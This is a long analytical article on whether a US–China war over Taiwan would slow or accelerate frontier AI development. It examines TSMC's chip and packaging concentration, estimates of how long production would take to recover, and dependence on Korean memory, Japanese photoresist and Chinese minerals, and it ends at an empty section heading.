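# Would a US–China war slow or accelerate frontier AI development?

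## The question, the inputs to frontier AI, and the published forecasts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The United States and China do almost all of that work, and both depend for much of their hardware on factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. A war between them, most likely over Taiwan, would cut the supply of advanced chips, disrupt the financial markets that fund data centers, and divide a research community drawn from both countries. It would also bring mobilization, larger defense budgets, and military demand for AI. The loss of chips and investment would slow AI development, while military money and urgency could speed it up. The net effect depends partly on how long the war lasts. The question concerns a conventional war and is separate from how likely such a war is.

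In December 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are only a few months behind, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. By some counts China is ahead. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 came from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Because this is only one service, its traffic roughly indicates how much models are used, but it is poor evidence of which model is best.

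### What a frontier model takes

Building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, money, researchers and shared knowledge about methods. Chips supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) treats compute as the main physical input. According to figures Akimitsu cites, training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, so a developer on that path needs about four times as much each year. If deliveries of new chips stopped, installed compute (the chips already running in data centers) would remain but stop growing.

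Electricity limits American AI with or without a war. Data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and the projections in Akimitsu's paper range from 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028. A new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. The shortage is often local. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a country can have enough electricity overall and still lack the lines and substations to deliver it to a particular region.

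Epoch AI thinks total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, most of it private money from the cash flows of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon and from the bond market. As Marciniak notes, developers commit this money before they know what a model will earn. The spending is therefore vulnerable to a loss of confidence.

Researchers are few and live close together. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) place most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and think that losing thousands of them could plausibly set AI back by years. Shared knowledge covers published papers, open code and the know-how that engineers take from one company to the next. It raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so it can partly make up for missing chips.

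### One chip from design to data center

American companies usually design AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the main designers; Broadcom works with large data-center operators such as Google on chips for their own use. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For processor chips made with the newest processes, known as leading-edge logic, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

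The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, which comes in stacks and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a working chip, and TSMC does about 90 percent of that too, mostly in Taiwan. Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell build the chips into racks at plants in Asia, the United States and Mexico. The racks go into data centers, and the United States has a disproportionate share of those built for AI. American-designed processors are therefore packaged with Korean memory in Taiwan, then shipped back across the Pacific as hardware.

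Akimitsu measures how concentrated the suppliers are at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of their market shares and multiplies by 10,000, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and ASML's machines 10,000. China's strength is further back in the supply chain, in minerals. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts.

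A narrow step can hurt its customers through a higher price or through a missing product, and for AI the missing product is much the worse of the two. Akimitsu sets out why. Write C for the cost of making a product, p for the price of one input and θ for that input's share of the cost. Then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

so a 1 percent rise in the input's price adds about θ percent to the cost. When θ is tiny, even a large price rise hardly matters. But if the input cannot be had at all, the product cannot be made, however small θ was.

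The 2026 war in Iran tested how higher energy prices affect chip production. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, but TSMC's power bill for 2024 was only about $3 billion, under 3 percent of its revenue. Epoch AI judged that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the chip plants. Its explicitly tentative analysis, written in April, concluded that even many more months of closure would probably not matter hugely for AI. This offers some reassurance about distant wars but applies poorly to a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips itself.

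### Slower or faster, for whom and by when

"Slower" can describe improvement in the world's best model, progress within one country, or the closing of the gap between the two countries. A war could move these in different directions. If American labs lost most of their new chips and Chinese labs lost an even larger share, both countries would slow down and the world's best model would improve more slowly, but the American lead would grow. If American investment collapsed while Chinese labs kept working, the American lead would shrink. If China then took the lead, the world's best model would improve at China's pace.

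*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, describes the second case, in which economic warfare ends the American AI boom and China's industry becomes the world's leader by 2030 or earlier. One reader replied that a halt in trade between the two countries could cause an economic crisis severe enough to hinder AI in both. Neither the post nor the reply includes numerical estimates of these effects. Secrecy would make the question harder to settle by observation, because a government could keep the best model inside a closed program, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

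The answer also depends on when progress is measured. In an invented example, a war stops all progress for two years, after which military money and new factories make it 25 percent faster than it would have been in peace. Eight years at the faster pace equal ten peacetime years, so progress catches up with the peacetime path ten years after the war began and is ahead from then on. Anyone judging at year three would see only a slowdown. If the later gain were 10 percent, catching up would take 22 years. A modest disagreement about the postwar pace can therefore reverse the answer for more than a decade.

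### What forecasters have published

Very few people have published a view on whether a war would slow or accelerate frontier AI overall, and no detailed model of the question seems to exist. Research on such a war tends to cover its economic effects but not its effects on AI. Insurance Journal (2026) carried an estimate that a US–China war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11 percent and America's by 6.6 percent in the first year, with no figure for AI progress. AI forecasts mostly leave out war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, for not mentioning a possible conflict in its overall forecasts.

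That post also gives the clearest forecast of whether a war would slow or accelerate AI. Its writer, who claims no expertise on China, is nearly sure that fighting over Taiwan would slow AI development, because developers would lose much of their supply of new chips. The recovery times the post cites range from 20 months to about 15 years, so the size of the slowdown is far less certain than its direction.

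The writer is unsure how a war would affect the gap between the two countries. Both rely heavily on Taiwan for chips. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to Chinese buyers, and it would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel can make. China's chip plants are less advanced but would be hard to stop without bombing them. The writer thinks the balance depends on how quickly each country can raise its own production, and asks for someone to model this.

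The post also describes how a war could turn into an AI race. If, during the fighting, leaders on either side came to see advanced AI as decisive, the writer expects secret state programs like the Manhattan Project, attacks on chip plants and data centers, and little room for safety research. Such programs could bring AI a great deal of public money. But the writer also says the two countries might sabotage each other badly enough to delay AI significantly, and does not estimate which effect would be larger.

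In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They counted war among the events that could derail it. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent, and the chance that such a war would delay the technology past that year at 75 percent. Together, these gave a 30 percent chance that war would derail transformative AGI and a 70 percent chance that it would not. Most of the risk came from Taiwan. They expected an invasion to delay AI by years, because other foundries would have no free capacity and moving a chip design to a different manufacturing process is slow.

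The 75 percent is the chance of missing the 2043 deadline, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how much a war would slow AI. The two forecasters thought that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, would most likely come in the last five years before then, when even a modest delay would be enough to miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use a substantially lower figure. Their list of mechanisms is also one-sided. It includes wrecked chip plants and data centers, halted shipping, drafted engineers, frightened investors and chips diverted to the war effort, but leaves out the possibility of a government responding to war by spending heavily on AI.

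In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, traders bet on whether the boost from massive military research would outweigh the damage to the chip industry. In a copy from December 2025, the market stood at 18 percent for yes, with about fifteen traders. All bets are canceled if no war happens, so the price is meant to be a forecast conditional on war. The organizer plans to settle the bets using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AGI will arrive, which is a weak measure because that date moves for many reasons besides war. One trader thought a war would be too short for military research to outweigh the chip shortage. Another pointed out that if a war happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The market is weak evidence because it is so small and uses play money. It also mostly reflects the same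 argument about lost chips that the other forecasters make, so the agreement among them should not count as several independent findings.

The closest thing to a model is an amateur simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* It uses the two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, one American and one Chinese, and assumes an invasion cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government then gives that company its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. If the invasion happens in November 2026 and the factor is 18, the post's figures imply that for about ten months the merged company has more compute than it would have had in peacetime, and less after that. The merger adds no chips to the country's total, but it gives the leading developer more, so the best model could improve faster for a time even while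 the rest of the industry is short of chips.

The simulation's results for the gap depend on how progress responds to compute. If progress rises in direct proportion to compute, the American and Chinese companies finish the same amount of computing at about the same time, and the American lead disappears. If it rises only with the square root of compute, the American company keeps its lead unless China steals one of its models. Both versions assume the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year throughout the war, which is hard to reconcile with the post's premise that the invasion leaves both countries with only domestic chips. The merged American company enters the war with about five times the compute of its Chinese rival, so its lead would last if Chinese growth stalled too.

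## Losing Taiwan's chip factories and the time needed to replace them

Most forecasts that a war would slow AI start from the loss of Taiwan's chip plants. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many AI chips are made partly or wholly in Taiwan, and on how long plants elsewhere would take to replace that production.

### Taiwan's share of AI chips

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips range from 62 to 97 percent. Bloomberg gives the lowest, 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a February 2026 investigation by New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle, gives 90 percent for high-end chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used 97 percent in a speech at Davos in January 2026, which Mickle says slightly overstates industry estimates.

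The figures probably differ because they count different things. A capacity figure includes every plant able to run an advanced process, including Intel's, which mostly make Intel's own processors. A count of chips sold gives little weight to plants that are idle or closed to outside customers. Taiwan's share also depends on which generations of manufacturing count as advanced, because it rises with each new one. Names such as "3 nanometer" label these generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to the industry site SemiWiki, TSMC's 3 nm process has no competition among contract chipmakers. Zhang's (张) *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, puts 3 nm and 2 nm chips at 41 percent of the company's wafer revenue, and TSMC still makes all of those chips in Taiwan.

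The higher figures are the better guide for AI chips because nearly all the important designers use TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that TSMC makes even OpenAI's first in-house chip, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom.

Packaging makes the dispute over logic less important. A finished AI chip avoids Taiwan only if every production step happens elsewhere, so the share of chips that could do without Taiwan is at most the smallest share available elsewhere at any step. On Bloomberg's figure, 38 percent of advanced logic capacity is outside Taiwan. But TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, nearly all of it on the island, so only about 10 percent of finished chips could avoid Taiwan whichever logic figure is right. The packaging figure is thinly documented. Akimitsu's concentration index for packaging, 8,100,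 is 90 squared, so it is not independent evidence for the 90 percent share. Better evidence that alternatives are scarce comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in which the chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

Servers also depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply partners there, and AMD's rival system uses several Taiwanese packaging firms and server makers. Processors made elsewhere might therefore sit unused for lack of other parts.

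### How production could stop without a successful invasion

China could destroy the plants with missiles without landing troops, according to *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. There are few targets, since TSMC makes its 2 nm chips at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and has its main 3 nm plants in Tainan. Hsinchu is next to the beaches that Mickle describes as the island's best place for an amphibious assault, so fighting could damage the plants there even if neither side aimed at them.

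Stratechery also argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC. This is speculation, and China would lose chips too, but that loss may be becoming less damaging to China. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC.

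A cyberattack on the plants or the power grid would do less lasting damage. Chip plants often have their own power systems and other safeguards, and if the machinery survived, output could return once engineers had restored the software. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to be used for pressure short of war than to remove Taiwan's output permanently.

Cutting off fuel would take longer to work but would be harder to fix from inside Taiwan. Natural gas, which arrives by ship, generated about 42 percent of Taiwan's power in 2024 according to official statistics, above Epoch AI's range of 30 to 40 percent. The share rose to nearly half in 2025, after the last nuclear reactor closed. Reports in 2026 put the island's gas reserve at about 11 days. During the Iran war that spring, TSMC executives told investors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)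 that the government had secured enough gas through at least May. The government could find other sellers because tankers could still dock, but new contracts would not help if a blockade kept the tankers out.

TSMC could shut down before or after Taiwan's 11-day gas reserve runs out. Halving gas use would stretch the reserve to 22 days, the government could supply chip plants before homes and offices, and coal power plants would run until their own stocks ran out. But chip plants need steady power around the clock, and an unstable grid could spoil wafers partway through production long before the gas ran out.

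Chemicals pose a similar problem. TSMC buys helium, hydrogen and specialty gases from suppliers in several regions and keeps safety stocks. Both helped protect it when the Iran war disrupted one region, but having many suppliers gives no protection when all their ships must pass the same blockade.

The machines also need constant maintenance. Engineers from ASML and other toolmakers work beside TSMC's own staff, and many would leave if war looked likely. Taiwanese engineers might be called up, flee or stay home with their families. Someone might also disable the plants to keep them from China. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could shut down the extreme-ultraviolet machines remotely.

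How long the loss lasts depends heavily on whether the plants are shut down or destroyed. Plants that stopped for lack of gas might restart within months of a ceasefire if their staff and machines were still there. Plants wrecked by missiles would take years to rebuild. Most published recovery estimates assume something close to permanent loss, so they overstate the delay from a short blockade.

### Why China would probably not gain a working TSMC

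An army that captured TSMC's factories would still lack most of what makes them productive. TSMC's advantage is getting a high share of working chips from very difficult processes, which depends on the skill of thousands of engineers. Some would escape, and others would have little reason to work hard for an occupier. ASML and the American and Japanese toolmakers would almost certainly stop sending parts and technicians. Wei says TSMC's business rests on technology, manufacturing and customer trust, and American customers would lose that trust immediately.

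Huawei and Alibaba design AI chips and would want to use Taiwan's plants, so losing Nvidia's orders would not by itself leave the plants idle. If the machines survived, Chinese engineers could study them, strip them for parts and perhaps keep some older production lines running. Over several years that might help China's chip industry, but it would do little for China's supply of advanced chips during the war.

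Beijing does not seem to be counting on Taiwan's chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's interest in Taiwan long predates the AI boom and does not depend on economic gain. A plan to stop Chinese companies from using TSMC would also make little sense if the goal were to take over its production.

### Why chip buyers stayed in Taiwan

American officials had warned the chip industry for years that it could lose Taiwan's factories. Mickle describes a classified White House briefing for chip executives in the fall of 2021, where the executives doubted that China would damage its own economy by attacking. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told them that an autocrat might accept such damage, and the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study the loss of Taiwan. McKinsey's confidential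 report predicted the worst American economic crisis since the Great Depression.

Congress then provided about $50 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking through the CHIPS Act of 2022. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all promised new plants, but they also needed customers for them. Chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more than Taiwanese ones, and those from TSMC's Arizona site would be a generation older. Intel and Samsung had fallen behind TSMC technically, and buyers doubted they would catch up. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who ran the subsidy program, found no customers willing to commit to buying from their planned plants.

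In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence gave another secret briefing, to the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. They said China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Tim Cook of Apple later told officials that he slept with one eye open. The companies still placed no significant new orders for chips made in the United States, according to six people close to the industry. The US government later cut its grants to Intel and Samsung by a combined $2.3 billion, partly because the two chipmakers lacked customers.

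Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives reason, "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed." This makes some sense for a single company, because one that moved early would pay more for older chips every year while its rivals did not. It would have a supply they lacked if war came, but only if enough other firms had moved too, because a plant needs several large customers to be worth building.

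President Trump relied on tariffs instead. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told chip executives in September 2025 that companies should buy half their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100 percent tariff. The pressure led Nvidia to agree to buy more chips from Arizona and TSMC to add $100 billion to its plans there, and the US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel. Yet Mickle cites an industry forecast that the United States will make only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2030, much the same as in 2020, because other countries are building factories too. That figure covers all semiconductors, including the simple ones in cars and appliances, so it is a poor guide to US production of AI chips.

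Stratechery expects the chip shortage to do more than fear of war to reduce dependence on TSMC. If TSMC keeps building too slowly to meet demand for AI, its customers lose sales every quarter, which gives them a reason to help Intel or Samsung become real alternatives. Stratechery doubts that fear of war will ever end the dependence, since companies rarely pay to insure against a disaster that may not happen.

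### What plants in the United States could supply

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most important replacement, and its second plant is now due to start production earlier than planned. NIST, the US standards agency, said that under the Biden-era subsidy agreement the plant would start production in 2028. In January 2026, Wei moved the date to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. By October, the date was the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang.

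The dates below come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and, for equipment delivery, from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Phoenix plant | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
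| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

Workers have also started preparing the site for a fourth plant, and TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026. The company has committed a total of $265 billion to Arizona but has given no firm schedule for spending it.

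The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the first plant's yields, the share of usable chips from each wafer, are comparable to those in Taiwan. This resolves an old doubt about whether TSMC could make chips as well overseas. The Arizona site's technology is still behind Taiwan's. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before it will in Arizona, and 2 nm chips in late 2025. It introduces new processes in Taiwan first because they need close contact with its research teams, and Mickle reports that the Taiwanese government unofficially requires it to do so.

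Wafer volume is harder to establish. TSMC's original plan in 2020 was for 20,000 wafers a month at the first plant, according to *TSMC Arizona*, a Wikipedia entry, and actual output may differ. A rough calculation gives a sense of what that would mean for AI. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area S, the number of whole chips on the wafer is about

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

A 300-millimeter wafer holds about 65 large AI processor dies of about 800 square millimeters each. If 70 percent of the dies work and each finished processor uses two, a wafer yields about 23 processors. Twenty thousand wafers a month would yield about 450,000 processors, or more than 5 million a year. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of processors.

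That is an upper limit, since it assumes the entire plant makes AI chips. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites a report that customers have already booked all the output of four American plants. Still, a government willing to take capacity from phones could get a substantial number of AI processors from one working plant. They would be older designs, because Nvidia could not quickly redesign a 3 nm chip for a 4 nm line.

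Packaging is the bigger obstacle. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States. Mickle points out that the chip was unfinished and had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's Arizona packaging plant has no opening date. In a war this year, Phoenix could produce good AI dies, but there would be few places to package them.

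Intel could help ease the packaging shortage with EMIB-T, its method for joining processors and memory, which customers are showing interest in. Wei said in July that the technology looked good and that extra capacity elsewhere would be welcome. Designers would have to adapt their chips to the different package, and Intel would have to expand production. But a packaging plant is simpler than a chip plant, so the packaging shortage could probably be resolved sooner than a shortage of 3 nm wafers.

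Intel's newest manufacturing process, 18A, went into production in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for Intel's own chips. As of February 2026, Nvidia had invested $5 billion in Intel and Apple was evaluating its manufacturing, but neither had moved a major product to Intel. Samsung won Tesla as the first customer for its plant in Taylor, Texas, in July 2025. Elon Musk sought the deal partly because he was concerned about an attack on Taiwan, according to people who spoke to Mickle. He also plans his own chip plant, Terafab, and TSMC has discussed using some of its capacity. None of these plants has a record of making leading AI chips in volume.

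TSMC's Phoenix plants also rely on about 2,000 Taiwanese staff. The city puts the company's total workforce there at more than 3,500, so if both figures count the same people, more than half are Taiwanese. Those already in Arizona could keep working during a war, although many would have families in danger. The plants would lose the specialists who fly in from Taiwan and remote help from engineers there. The Council on Foreign Relations says shortages of labor and water could slow expansion in Arizona even in peacetime.

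If all the announced plants are built, Arizona would have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips. Taiwan would still have much more. TSMC is building 13 advanced plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

### Estimates of the delay, from 20 months to 15 years

The shortest published estimate is that rivals would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC. This is plausible only as the time needed to match TSMC's technology, not its output. Wei says TSMC itself needs two to three years to build a plant, so any chips that arrived within 20 months would have to come from plants that already exist or are nearly finished. Samsung and Intel would also need their Taiwanese suppliers, or substitutes for them. Intel's recent progress makes it somewhat more believable than it was a few years ago that rivals could match the technology in 20 months,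 but the estimate is almost no help in predicting when supply would recover.

Estimates of a few years, like the one from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, depend largely on how fast other plants can add capacity. TSMC's first Arizona plant took over four years to go from announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024. Experience seems to be speeding up some of the work. TrendForce reports that TSMC is shortening the construction time for overseas plants, which used to be about six quarters. But production starts long after construction ends. TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona plant in 2025 and will need until late 2027 to reach volume production there.

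Wei gives a longer figure of five to seven years, with "no shortcuts," for developing an entirely new process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume. A country replacing lost 3 nm production would not need to invent the process again if TSMC's staff and records in Arizona survived, so seven years is too pessimistic for that case. Wei also says that a customer switching to another foundry needs about five years, because it has to learn the new process and make test chips before volume production can start. As TSMC's chief executive, Wei has an interest in making rivals look like poor substitutes, but Stratechery independently says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

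The longest estimate, made in 2022, is about 15 years. It assumed that Taiwan's plants, suppliers and engineers would all be lost, that replacing them would cost trillions of dollars, and that world production would meanwhile fall to the level of the early 2000s. The last assumption is outdated, because TSMC now makes 4 nm chips in Arizona at Taiwanese yields and will soon make 3 nm chips there, so the world would keep far better technology than it had in 2002. Volume remains a concern, because AI has greatly increased the amount of production to replace. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

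Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as recovery. Suppose a share s of advanced production survives and the survivors double their output every D years. The time to return to the prewar volume is

t = D × log₂(1/s)

With doubling every two years, an invented but fairly optimistic rate, a surviving share of 10 percent takes 6.6 years to regain the old volume. If 38 percent survives, as Bloomberg's capacity figure would suggest, it takes 2.8 years. But production would also have grown without a war. If peacetime output doubles every P years, catching up with it takes

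t = log₂(1/s) / (1/D − 1/P)

If P is four years, the same two cases take 13.3 and 5.6 years. Estimates that assume the same rate of rebuilding can therefore range from a few years to more than a decade, depending on how much production survives and whether the target is the prewar level or the level production would have reached without a war.

Rebuilding might go faster than peacetime experience suggests. Toolmakers could no longer deliver to Taiwan, so lithography machines meant for the 13 new plants there could go to Arizona, Texas, Japan or South Korea, and the third Phoenix plant might get its equipment early. Governments could also waive permits, and they could guarantee orders to make up for the lack of customers that held back Intel and Samsung. The main limit would then be trained people, since most of the engineers who know how to start up a new TSMC plant are in Taiwan.

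If the Taiwanese plants were permanently lost in the next year or so, a reasonable guess is that small numbers of new AI chips would appear within one to two years, as packaging plants opened outside Taiwan, and that production would take five to ten years to return to prewar volumes. The estimate depends most on what happens to TSMC's engineers. If several thousand of them reached the United States or Japan early in the war, the shorter times would be more likely.

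## South Korean memory, Japanese materials and Chinese minerals

Moving production out of Taiwan would not be enough to restore the supply of AI chips. Replacement plants would still need memory from South Korea and chemicals from Japan, and their toolmakers and the data centers that use the chips need Chinese minerals. A war could interrupt all of these supplies.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix had 50 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인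 분석* (권, 2026).

Bernstein used export statistics for the Korean provinces where Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM. Samsung packages it in South Chungcheong, and SK Hynix produces it in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The method works only if nearly all of their HBM is exported from Korea, so the share of HBM made outside Korea is probably no higher than Micron's 18 percent. Micron is American, but most of its memory plants are in Taiwan and Japan, so a war over Taiwan would threaten part of that 18 percent too.

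Memory makers have little to spare, so nobody is likely to have a large stock of unsold HBM. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's figures. This implies that the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Most of the big new plants will not open until 2028. 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026) cites a forecast that contract prices, including HBM, will rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter.

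AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system comes with 1.5 terabytes of it, about three times as much as in the previous generation. Memory plants can switch products. When approval of its newest HBM ran late this year, SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM. In wartime, a surviving plant could shift capacity from phone and PC memory to HBM, although it would also need the special equipment for stacking chips.

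### Japanese chemicals, wafers and tools

Photoresist is a light-sensitive liquid that chipmakers spread on a wafer before printing each layer of circuits. The kind that matters for leading AI chips is used with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make about 90 percent of it, according to Digital Today. Estimates of Japan's share of all photoresist vary more, from just over 70 percent in Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* to 91 percent in a Nikkei figure that TrendForce cites.

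Photoresist also spoils, so chipmakers cannot store years of it. High-end types last three to six months, according to a Taiwanese report cited by TrendForce (2025). A pseudonymous Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to 12 months for photoresist in general. Switching suppliers is slow because each new generation of chips takes hundreds of rounds of testing between the photoresist maker and the foundry, according to Tom's Hardware. If approving a replacement took about a year, a plant with six months of stock would stand idle for about six months even if another supplier had enough to sell. JSR has sites in the United States and Belgium, which might shorten the gap if they could make the same formulas in volume.

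Disruption to Japan's other supplies would take longer to matter. Shin-Etsu and Sumco make roughly half the world's silicon wafers, which store well. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the base beneath an AI processor. SemiAnalysis found some years ago that Tokyo Electron had the whole market for machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist. Installed machines would keep working until they needed parts that only Tokyo Electron could supply.

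Japan has restricted these exports before. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labor in the Second World War, it began requiring individual licenses to ship photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a specialty plastic to South Korea. Supply to Samsung and SK Hynix tightened at once, according to Asia Times, and Japan kept the curbs until March 2023. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that the Korean companies asked for early deliveries of unrestricted goods such as wafers and polishing slurries. But Japan continued to grant licenses, and neither company had to stop production. The dispute therefore provides evidence about the effects of delays and paperwork, but little about the effects of a complete cutoff.

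It also changed what Korea depends on. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, a staff paper from the US International Trade Commission, predicted that Korean chipmakers would buy less from Japan across the whole supply chain. Korea turned to China for hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to clean and etch wafers. *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China*, a Borecraft blog post and a weak source, puts China's share of the raw material at around 90 percent. If that is roughly right, Korea became more exposed to a war with China as it reduced its dependence on Japan.

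### Chinese minerals and electrical equipment

China's hold on minerals comes mostly from refining. On Akimitsu's concentration index, rare-earth processing scores 8,100 and graphite processing 8,649, which correspond to one country doing about 90 and 93 percent of the processing. Reserves are much less concentrated. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of processing aluminum ore, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants.

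Beijing has repeatedly limited mineral exports. It banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, required licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, and announced much broader rules that October. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended the ban and the October rules for about a year but kept the April license requirements. Pham and Scholten (2026) note in *The Chain of Peace* that the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced no concrete framework for export controls. China and Japan have also restricted sales to each other, according to DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance*. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's temporary helium export ban* that China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, 2026.

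In a war, China would presumably stop all of these exports to the United States and its allies. This would probably affect chip plants slowly. They use little gallium or germanium, so a company can cheaply stockpile enough to last a long time. Rare earths are used in polishing powders and in magnets for the motors in chipmaking machines, so a shortage would delay new machines more than it would stop existing ones.

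Data centers need transformers to step down power from the grid and batteries to cover interruptions. China is the largest producer of both, and its graphite goes into batteries made elsewhere. Losing these supplies would delay new data centers without affecting chip production. If Taiwan's plants had stopped, few new chips would be available to install, so the equipment shortage would matter most once chip supply began to recover.

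### Could Korean and Japanese plants keep running?

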